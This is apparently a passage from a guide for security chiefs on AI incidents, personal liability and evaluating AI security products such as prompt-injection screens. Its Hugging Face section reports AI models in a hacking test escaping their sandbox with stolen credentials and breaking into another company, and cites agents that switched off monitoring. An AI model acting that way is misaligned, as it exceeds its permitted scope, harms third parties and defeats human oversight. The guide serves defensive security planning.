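Many marketing departments would be tempted to write the statement in the first row, and the second is similar in kind to what the SEC alleged about SolarWinds. The third is the most dangerous because people write such sentences in the first hours of an incident, when they know least. A report that gives the facts known so far and promises an update is safer than a confident one.

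Two American cases, one of them abandoned, are little evidence for a general rule, and other laws can apply to individuals in different ways. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers sectors from energy to online marketplaces, requires a company's management body to approve and oversee its security measures. The body can be held liable if the company breaks the rules on those measures. This provision does not normally apply to a CISO who does not sit on that body.

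Some CISOs conclude instead that it is safer to write less down. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports industry leaders' fear that the SEC's approach would "weaponize" honest internal assessments and discourage CISOs from recording weaknesses. The fear has some basis, because if the shop published the sentence about credentials, its own evidence file would show that the CISO knew it was untrue.

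But without the file, the sentence would still be false, and the shop would be less likely to notice and correct it. The file also shows what the CISO did about the weakness and who agreed to wait until January. Deleting such records once an investigation has begun can itself be a crime. A CISO can better handle the risk by writing factually, with dates and consequences, and by asking a lawyer early which documents about an incident are confidential.

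### The break-in at Hugging Face

In a more recent case, OpenAI's models attacked another company during a July 2026 test of how well they could hack. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, the models had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get out of the sandbox and into the servers of Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it with the tests.

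OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Fifteen states then jointly demanded more openness from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued.

OpenAI announced the break-in, so the dispute is over California's claim that the company is to blame. The complaint accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", as quoted in AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety deceived the public, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for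 endangering or interfering with the public. It wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices in question, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

California still has to prove its allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. If other labs have the same problem, that does not settle whether OpenAI's precautions were adequate, but it may affect what a court considers reasonable.

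The suit concerns the company's duties, not a CISO's personal liability. If the state's theory succeeds, a company may be held responsible for what its AI does to strangers during a test, even if nobody told the AI to do it. The shop's assistant is far less capable than a model built to hack, but its test copy needs similar isolation. Besides using a dummy payment service, the copy should be unable to send email to real customers, because a successful test attack could otherwise cause a real leak.

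In the complaint, Bonta also uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, citing the company's report that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. Companies might publish less to avoid this risk, but Bonta also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency, so withholding the report would have given him further grounds for complaint.

### CISOs' worries about their own liability

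Pogorelec reports a Trellix survey of 600 CISOs in which 69% worried about their own liability and 92% said their accountability for insider incidents had grown this year. Trellix sells security products and benefits when CISOs are worried. The survey's questions were not specific to AI, and the published summary does not define "liability", so some respondents may have meant prosecution and others dismissal.

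Dismissal is a more realistic fear for CISOs than personal liability. Neither leading case produced a ruling that a CISO was personally liable for being breached, but an employer can replace a CISO after any embarrassing incident. In the survey, 63% of CISOs said they could not see well enough how employees use AI tools. A CISO in that position who signs a statement that the company has approved every AI tool in use takes an avoidable personal risk.

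### Accountability without authority

Many CISOs object less to the law than to their employers. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) reports the view of experts that a CISO's authority must match the accountability, since CISOs could otherwise take the blame for incidents they cannot prevent. Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Being accountable for an outcome means taking the blame if it is bad.
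2. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had the power to prevent it.
3. Once an AI application has a serious weakness that nobody can fix quickly, the only sure way to prevent harm is to restrict or stop it.
4. In some companies the CISO can only recommend this, and another executive decides.
5. In those companies, the CISO should not be accountable for the harm. The company should either give the CISO the authority to stop the application or make the person who has that authority accountable.

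The usual objection to the fourth premise is that a CISO who lacks the power to stop a system can still take the matter to the managing director or the board, put dissent on record, or refuse to certify. Refusing can have real force. If the CISO of a New York bank will not sign a false certification, the bank has to admit to its regulator that it fell short or explain why it has filed nothing. A CISO who had these options and used none of them can hardly claim to have been a bystander.

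However, none of these steps stops the application. Suppose the CISO warns on Monday that a fault has disabled the output filter, the managing director keeps the assistant running, and on Wednesday it sends out 200 customers' addresses. The managing director could have acted on the warning, but the CISO had no power to prevent the leak. The managing director may not even have understood the warning, as 74% of the CISOs in the Trellix survey said their board did not clearly understand insider risk. A CISO who refuses to sign may also lose the job, so refusal is a poor substitute for the authority to stop the application.

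The reply is right about the leak, but the objection is right that the CISO still has something to answer for. Escalation is part of the CISO's duty to the employer, so the CISO is accountable for whether the warning was prompt, clear and addressed to someone who could act. One line on page 40 of a quarterly report would not meet that duty. The managing director is accountable for the decision to keep the assistant running.

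The argument excuses a CISO only for harm that someone else had the power to prevent, and CISOs usually control many protections themselves, such as the screens, the alarms and the limits on an application's permissions. It also does not excuse a false statement, because a CISO can refuse to lie about an application without having authority over it.

At the shop, the CISO can block a release and the analyst on duty can switch off the refund tool. If either ignored an alarm, they could not claim that they lacked the authority to act. If someone else signs to accept a risk, the CISO is still accountable for how the signed document describes it.

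## Choosing and checking AI security products

The CISO is accountable for the shop's screens, alarms and permission limits, and hundreds of companies offer to supply them. Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), a vendor-maintained directory, listed 457 vendors in October 2026. It is safer to start with the company's needs and write each one as a test that a product could fail, because a CISO who starts with vendors' brochures will end up comparing features.

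### Visibility, skills and tools

SecurityBrief US's *CISOs warn AI adoption outpaces ability to secure it* (2026) reports a survey of 300 CISOs and other security leaders in North America. Half named a lack of internal expertise as a challenge in securing AI, 48% named limited visibility into how their company uses AI, and 36% named a shortage of AI-specific tools. In answer to a separate question, two-thirds said their visibility was limited.

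Pentera, which sells security validation and simulated attacks, commissioned the survey and benefits when security leaders doubt their defences. Even so, the shortage of tools came third. A product can improve visibility, but it also requires more expertise, because someone has to choose its settings, read its alarms and notice when it stops working.

Three-quarters of the respondents had extended older security controls to cover AI, and only 11% had tools designed for it. This can leave blind spots, as SecurityBrief US warns, but an older control is the better choice for several of the shop's needs. Cost is another reason to check before buying, since 78% pay for AI security from their existing security budget, where a new product has to displace something else.

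### Requirements that a product can fail

"Supports agent discovery" is a feature, and no product that has the feature can fail it. A requirement needs a result that would rule the product out:

| Need | Requirement | What might meet it without a new product |
|---|---|---|
| Finding AI applications | Find nine of ten test applications within a week, including one inside bought software | Cloud bills, network logs and purchasing records |
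| Screening | Meet the pass marks in a trial on the shop's own emails | Fixed rules in the application's code, for text the shop can list |
| Control of tool calls | Refuse a 101-euro refund, whatever the prompt contains | The refund code and database permissions |
| Usable logs | Let an analyst get from one refund to the full prompt and retrieved documents in ten minutes | The existing log system, if the application sends it these records |
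| Automated testing | Run on every release, and fail one in which the security team has planted a flaw | An open-source test tool in the build system |
| Evidence | Export every attempt with its date, result and version, in a format other software can read | Signed records from the build system |

The shop has already built most of this. It knows about its one assistant, the refund code enforces the cap, and the test system signs its records. The screen is the only obvious thing to buy. A company with 20 applications and thousands of employees has more reason to buy a discovery product, because it probably has some AI applications that nobody reported.

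Existing suppliers may cover more than a CISO expects. Zeltser, who maintains a catalogue of AI security products with Sounil Yu, points out that firms that scan code already check AI-generated code, because it is still code. Data security firms likewise cover training data, and cloud security firms cover the computers that run AI. New markets have formed around less familiar areas such as prompts and memory, agents' tools, agents' identities, and the models themselves.

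Buyers of testing services can start with OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, which aims to separate serious testing from "jailbreak-only" offers. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarises the criteria. Good signs include reproducible attacks that span several messages and human verification of serious findings. Bad signs include a stock list of jailbreaks sold as original work and a promise of complete coverage. A vendor that examines only the model's replies also fails, because it would miss a refund that the assistant issued without mentioning it. The criteria also include logs that allow an exact replay of an attack, so the shop can require the vendor to replay one finding in front of the AI team.

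### Product categories and labels

OWASP's *AI Security Landscape* is a directory of commercial and open-source products. The OWASP GenAI Security Project announced an expanded version in September 2026, with separate views for generative AI, agents and red teaming. Buyers can also filter it by stage in an application's life:

| Stage | Example | What it does, according to its entry |
|---|---|---|
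| Develop and experiment | Veza Access Requests | Grants temporary access to data and models |
| Test and evaluate | Promptfoo | Runs attack tests written for one application |
| Release | NeuralTrust Model Scanner | Searches models for unsafe code and tampering |
| Deploy and operate | NeuralTrust AI Runtime Security | Screens text and enforces rules on agents' tools |
| Monitor | Apex Security AI | Looks for attacks and exposed data in inputs and outputs |
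| Govern | Lumia Security | Gives visibility and control over the AI applications in use |

The stages are only a rough guide. Spro, a product that sits between users and model providers and detects prompt injection, is listed under "Govern", so a buyer who looked for screens under "Operate" would miss it. The directory is useful for finding candidates but is a poor basis for choosing between them. OWASP describes it as neither comprehensive nor an endorsement. Some of the listed companies, including F5 and NeuralTrust, also sponsor the project, according to an OWASP announcement (2026).

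Product labels are even less reliable. "Runtime protection" describes when a product works, but not what it checks or can stop. An older version of the directory, OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape*, tags Palo Alto Networks' AI Runtime Security with detecting malicious inputs, tracking compliance, and listing an AI system's components. NeuralTrust's product of almost the same name enforces rules on tools. Meta's Llama Guard is also listed under the "Operate" stage, but it only classifies text.

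The term "firewall" has the same problem. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the start-up's firewall for AI agents evaluates skills (packaged instructions), plugins (add-ons) and MCP servers (connections to outside tools), all of which extend what an agent can do. This firewall might stop the AI team from installing a malicious plugin, but the shop would need something else to screen customers' emails.

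A vendor could use the term "runtime protection" for a text screen, a tool-call control or a monitoring product. A buyer can tell them apart by asking what the product receives and what it can stop. Suppose an email contains instructions that cause the assistant to request a refund of 101 euros. A text screen receives the email and can hold it. A tool-call control receives the refund request and can refuse it. A monitoring product receives a copy of both and can only raise an alarm.

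Few AI security products help with incident response or recovery. Zeltser's catalogue places 239 products in a grid of eight kinds of AI asset and six security functions. Almost half cover one cell, protecting the data an application handles at runtime. Only nine cover incident response, and two cover recovery. These counts are based on what products claim to cover, so the number that do it well may be lower. Zeltser attributes the gap to response and recovery depending more on people than on technology. After the false recall, somebody had to decide that 31 memory notes were false and delete them, and a CISO who spends the whole budget on screens will have no staff for such work.

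### A trial of two screens

Suppose the shop has shortlisted two input screens. It could run the trial like this:

1. The CISO and the AI team write down the pass marks before either vendor receives any data.
2. The AI team takes 6,000 past emails and replaces names, addresses and order numbers with made-up ones in the same format. Simply deleting them would leave a screen for personal data with nothing to find. The vendors get 2,000 emails for adjusting their settings, and the shop holds back 4,000.
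3. The team collects harmless emails that look suspicious, such as one from a customer who forwards a fake message from "the shop" and asks whether it is real. It counts alarms on these separately, because mixing them in would exaggerate the everyday rate.
4. The red team writes 200 attacks that neither vendor has seen, half of them in emails and half in product pages. It also runs them with both screens off, because the shop should not pay for resistance that the model already has.
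5. Testers then attack each product in ten one-day sessions, changing their approach after every result.

The third step follows SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), a testing company's plan for comparing such products. Eight of its 32 scenarios use harmless material, including order numbers that look like passwords and malicious text quoted for analysis. As in the fourth step, NSS Labs (2026), another testing company, does not show vendors all its test cases in advance. If a product runs in the vendor's cloud, the vendor receives the attacks during the trial, so the shop needs new attacks for the next trial.

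The results might look like this:

| Measure | Pass mark | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen attacks missed | At most 80 of 200 | 30 | 70 |
| False alarms on ordinary emails | At most 20 of 4,000 | 88 | 12 |
| Sessions with an alarm before the first successful attack | At least 8 of 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Delay added to 95% of emails | At most 5 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| Monthly cost, including staff time | At most €2,500 | €5,400 | €2,100 |

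Product A catches more attacks, adds less delay and has the cheaper licence, at 1,000 euros a month against 1,500. Without the pass marks, the shop would probably choose it. But with 2,000 emails a day, Product A would raise 44 false alarms. If each takes five minutes to review and an hour of staff time costs 40 euros, the reviews would cost 4,400 euros a month. Product B would raise six false alarms a day, which would cost 600 euros a month to review. Product A's shorter delay doesn't matter here because nobody notices two seconds in an exchange of emails, though a live chat would need a stricter pass mark for delay.

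The shop should also compare Product B with buying nothing. The largest loss from one injection is 105 euros, because the assistant has narrow access. To pay for itself, Product B would have to prevent 20 such losses a month. It catches 65% of unseen attacks, so this would require about 31 attacks a month that would otherwise succeed. This calculation leaves out early warning, which has some value. Unless attacks are that common, the shop could reasonably buy neither product and try a free classifier.

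### Published product tests

Independent tests can help a buyer draw up a shortlist. SecureIQLab considered 18 products for its comparison and tests them with the settings their vendors recommend, which many companies will use. NSS Labs tests products in eight areas without aiming to name a winner. It covers only the functions that each vendor publicly documents, so good reports on two products may cover different functions.

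A buyer should also look at how a test awards points. SecureIQLab gives a product 100% for blocking and logging an attack, 75% for blocking it without a usable log, and 25% for logging it but letting it through. The shop wants its input screen to flag suspicious emails and leave the decision to a person, so blocking an email without a usable log is worse than logging it and letting it through. The shop would have to recalculate the scores from the individual results to reflect this.

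How testers make their money also matters. IT Brief UK's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026) reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft, which all sell such protections, supported a white paper by NSS Labs on how to test them. SecureIQLab pays for its own test but lets vendors buy the right to use their results in marketing. Vendors with poor results are unlikely to buy that right, which is a good reason to ask for the comparative report instead of the one a vendor uses in its marketing.

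### What buyers forget to ask

When a security product fails, traffic either stops or passes unchecked. A vendor that promises 99.9% availability can still have 43 minutes of failure a month, in which the shop receives about 60 emails. If those emails pass unchecked, the shop has to rely on its other limits, and an attacker who can overload the product may be able to choose when it fails. As with a failure of the Guardian, the program that checks tool calls, the shop can hold refunds until the product is working again and let the assistant answer other emails. NSS Labs includes behaviour under stress and failure in its tests. The shop can test this during the trial by disconnecting the product for an hour and then making it respond very slowly. The slow test matters because an application may handle a dead service correctly but freeze while it waits for a slow one.

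A screen that runs in the vendor's cloud receives every customer's complaint. According to criteria summarised by Help Net Security, buyers should expect specific answers on how long the vendor keeps prompts, who can read them, and whether it passes them to a model provider. A vendor whose screen uses an LLM as a judge may send the text to another company, which is easy to overlook. The shop should also ask whether the vendor trains its detector on customers' prompts. If the shop deletes its own logs after 90 days but the vendor keeps a copy for two years, the complaints remain stored for two years. Some vendors offer a version that runs on the shop's own computers, which avoids most of these problems but requires the shop to maintain it.

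The product also needs its own access. A discovery tool may require read access to every cloud account, and a gateway holds the keys to the model provider. An attacker who took over such a product could have more power than one who fooled the assistant. The shop should give the product a separate identity with only the access it needs, then try to issue a refund with that identity. If the refund goes through, the product fails the trial, however well it detects attacks.

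Finally, the product must keep working when the shop changes its model. The change is unlikely to affect a screen that reads only the incoming email. A product that has learned the assistant's normal behaviour may raise an alarm at every reply, and one that reads tool calls may fail to parse a new format. NSS Labs includes integration with different models among its eight areas. The shop can run part of its trial with the model it expects to use next and repeat that part whenever it switches.

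### Start-ups with new owners

The vendor a company chooses may later be acquired. By March 2026, according to OWASP, Zscaler had bought SPLX, CrowdStrike had bought Pangea, F5 had bought CalypsoAI, Check Point had bought Lakera, and SentinelOne had bought Prompt Security, which runs the map of 457 vendors. SecureIQLab lists Securiti AI as a product of Veeam. According to the software review site Toolradar, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and OpenAI bought Promptfoo in March 2026. More than a tenth of the products in Zeltser's catalogue already have new owners, although the market is only a few years old.

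When a large company buys a small vendor, the vendor can become more likely to survive, and its product may work better with the buyer's other tools. But the customer may lose the product it tested. Toolradar reports that Palo Alto Networks absorbed Protect AI's standalone products into its own cloud security suite. A contract with a start-up should therefore give the shop notice of a sale, the right to leave if the product changes substantially, and an export of the shop's logs, rules and test results. The shop should try the export during the trial, because the people who could fix it may leave after a sale.

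### Tests and protection from one vendor

Many vendors sell both a screen and the tests meant to show whether it works. CalypsoAI's entry in the OWASP directory covers testing, defence and monitoring, and its new owner, F5, also has a red-teaming product there. Buying both from one vendor is convenient because an attack found in testing can become a rule in the screen the same day, and a security team short of expertise has only one product to learn.

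Palo Alto Networks goes further and describes a trend of organisations rejecting agent security tools that work separately from their other security systems. The company sells the kind of platform that would replace those tools. Pentera's survey only weakly supports this claim. In it, 58% of security leaders said that AI influences their plans to reduce the number of security tools, but only 3% were actively doing so because of AI.

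The conflict of interest can distort results in either direction, because alarming results help a vendor sell the screen and reassuring ones help it renew the contract. Even a scrupulous vendor's test will consist largely of attacks that the screen already recognises if the same researchers write the attacks and train the detector.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a related concern, since a company that sells models now owns a tool that customers use to test them. Toolradar reports that teams worried about independence have objected, but it does not report that any test has become weaker. The core of the tool remains open source, so anyone can read the tests, change them or add new ones. This protects customers against hidden changes to existing tests, but less against attacks for which the owner never adds tests.

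The convenience of the vendor's own test suite is worth having for everyday tests during development, because later tests may still catch a flaw it misses. The tests used to decide on a release or on renewing the vendor's contract should come from someone else. The shop can use its red team's 200 attacks for this, replacing those that the vendor has seen. If the screen catches 99% of the attacks in the vendor's suite but 65% of the shop's, the shop should base its decisions on the 65%.
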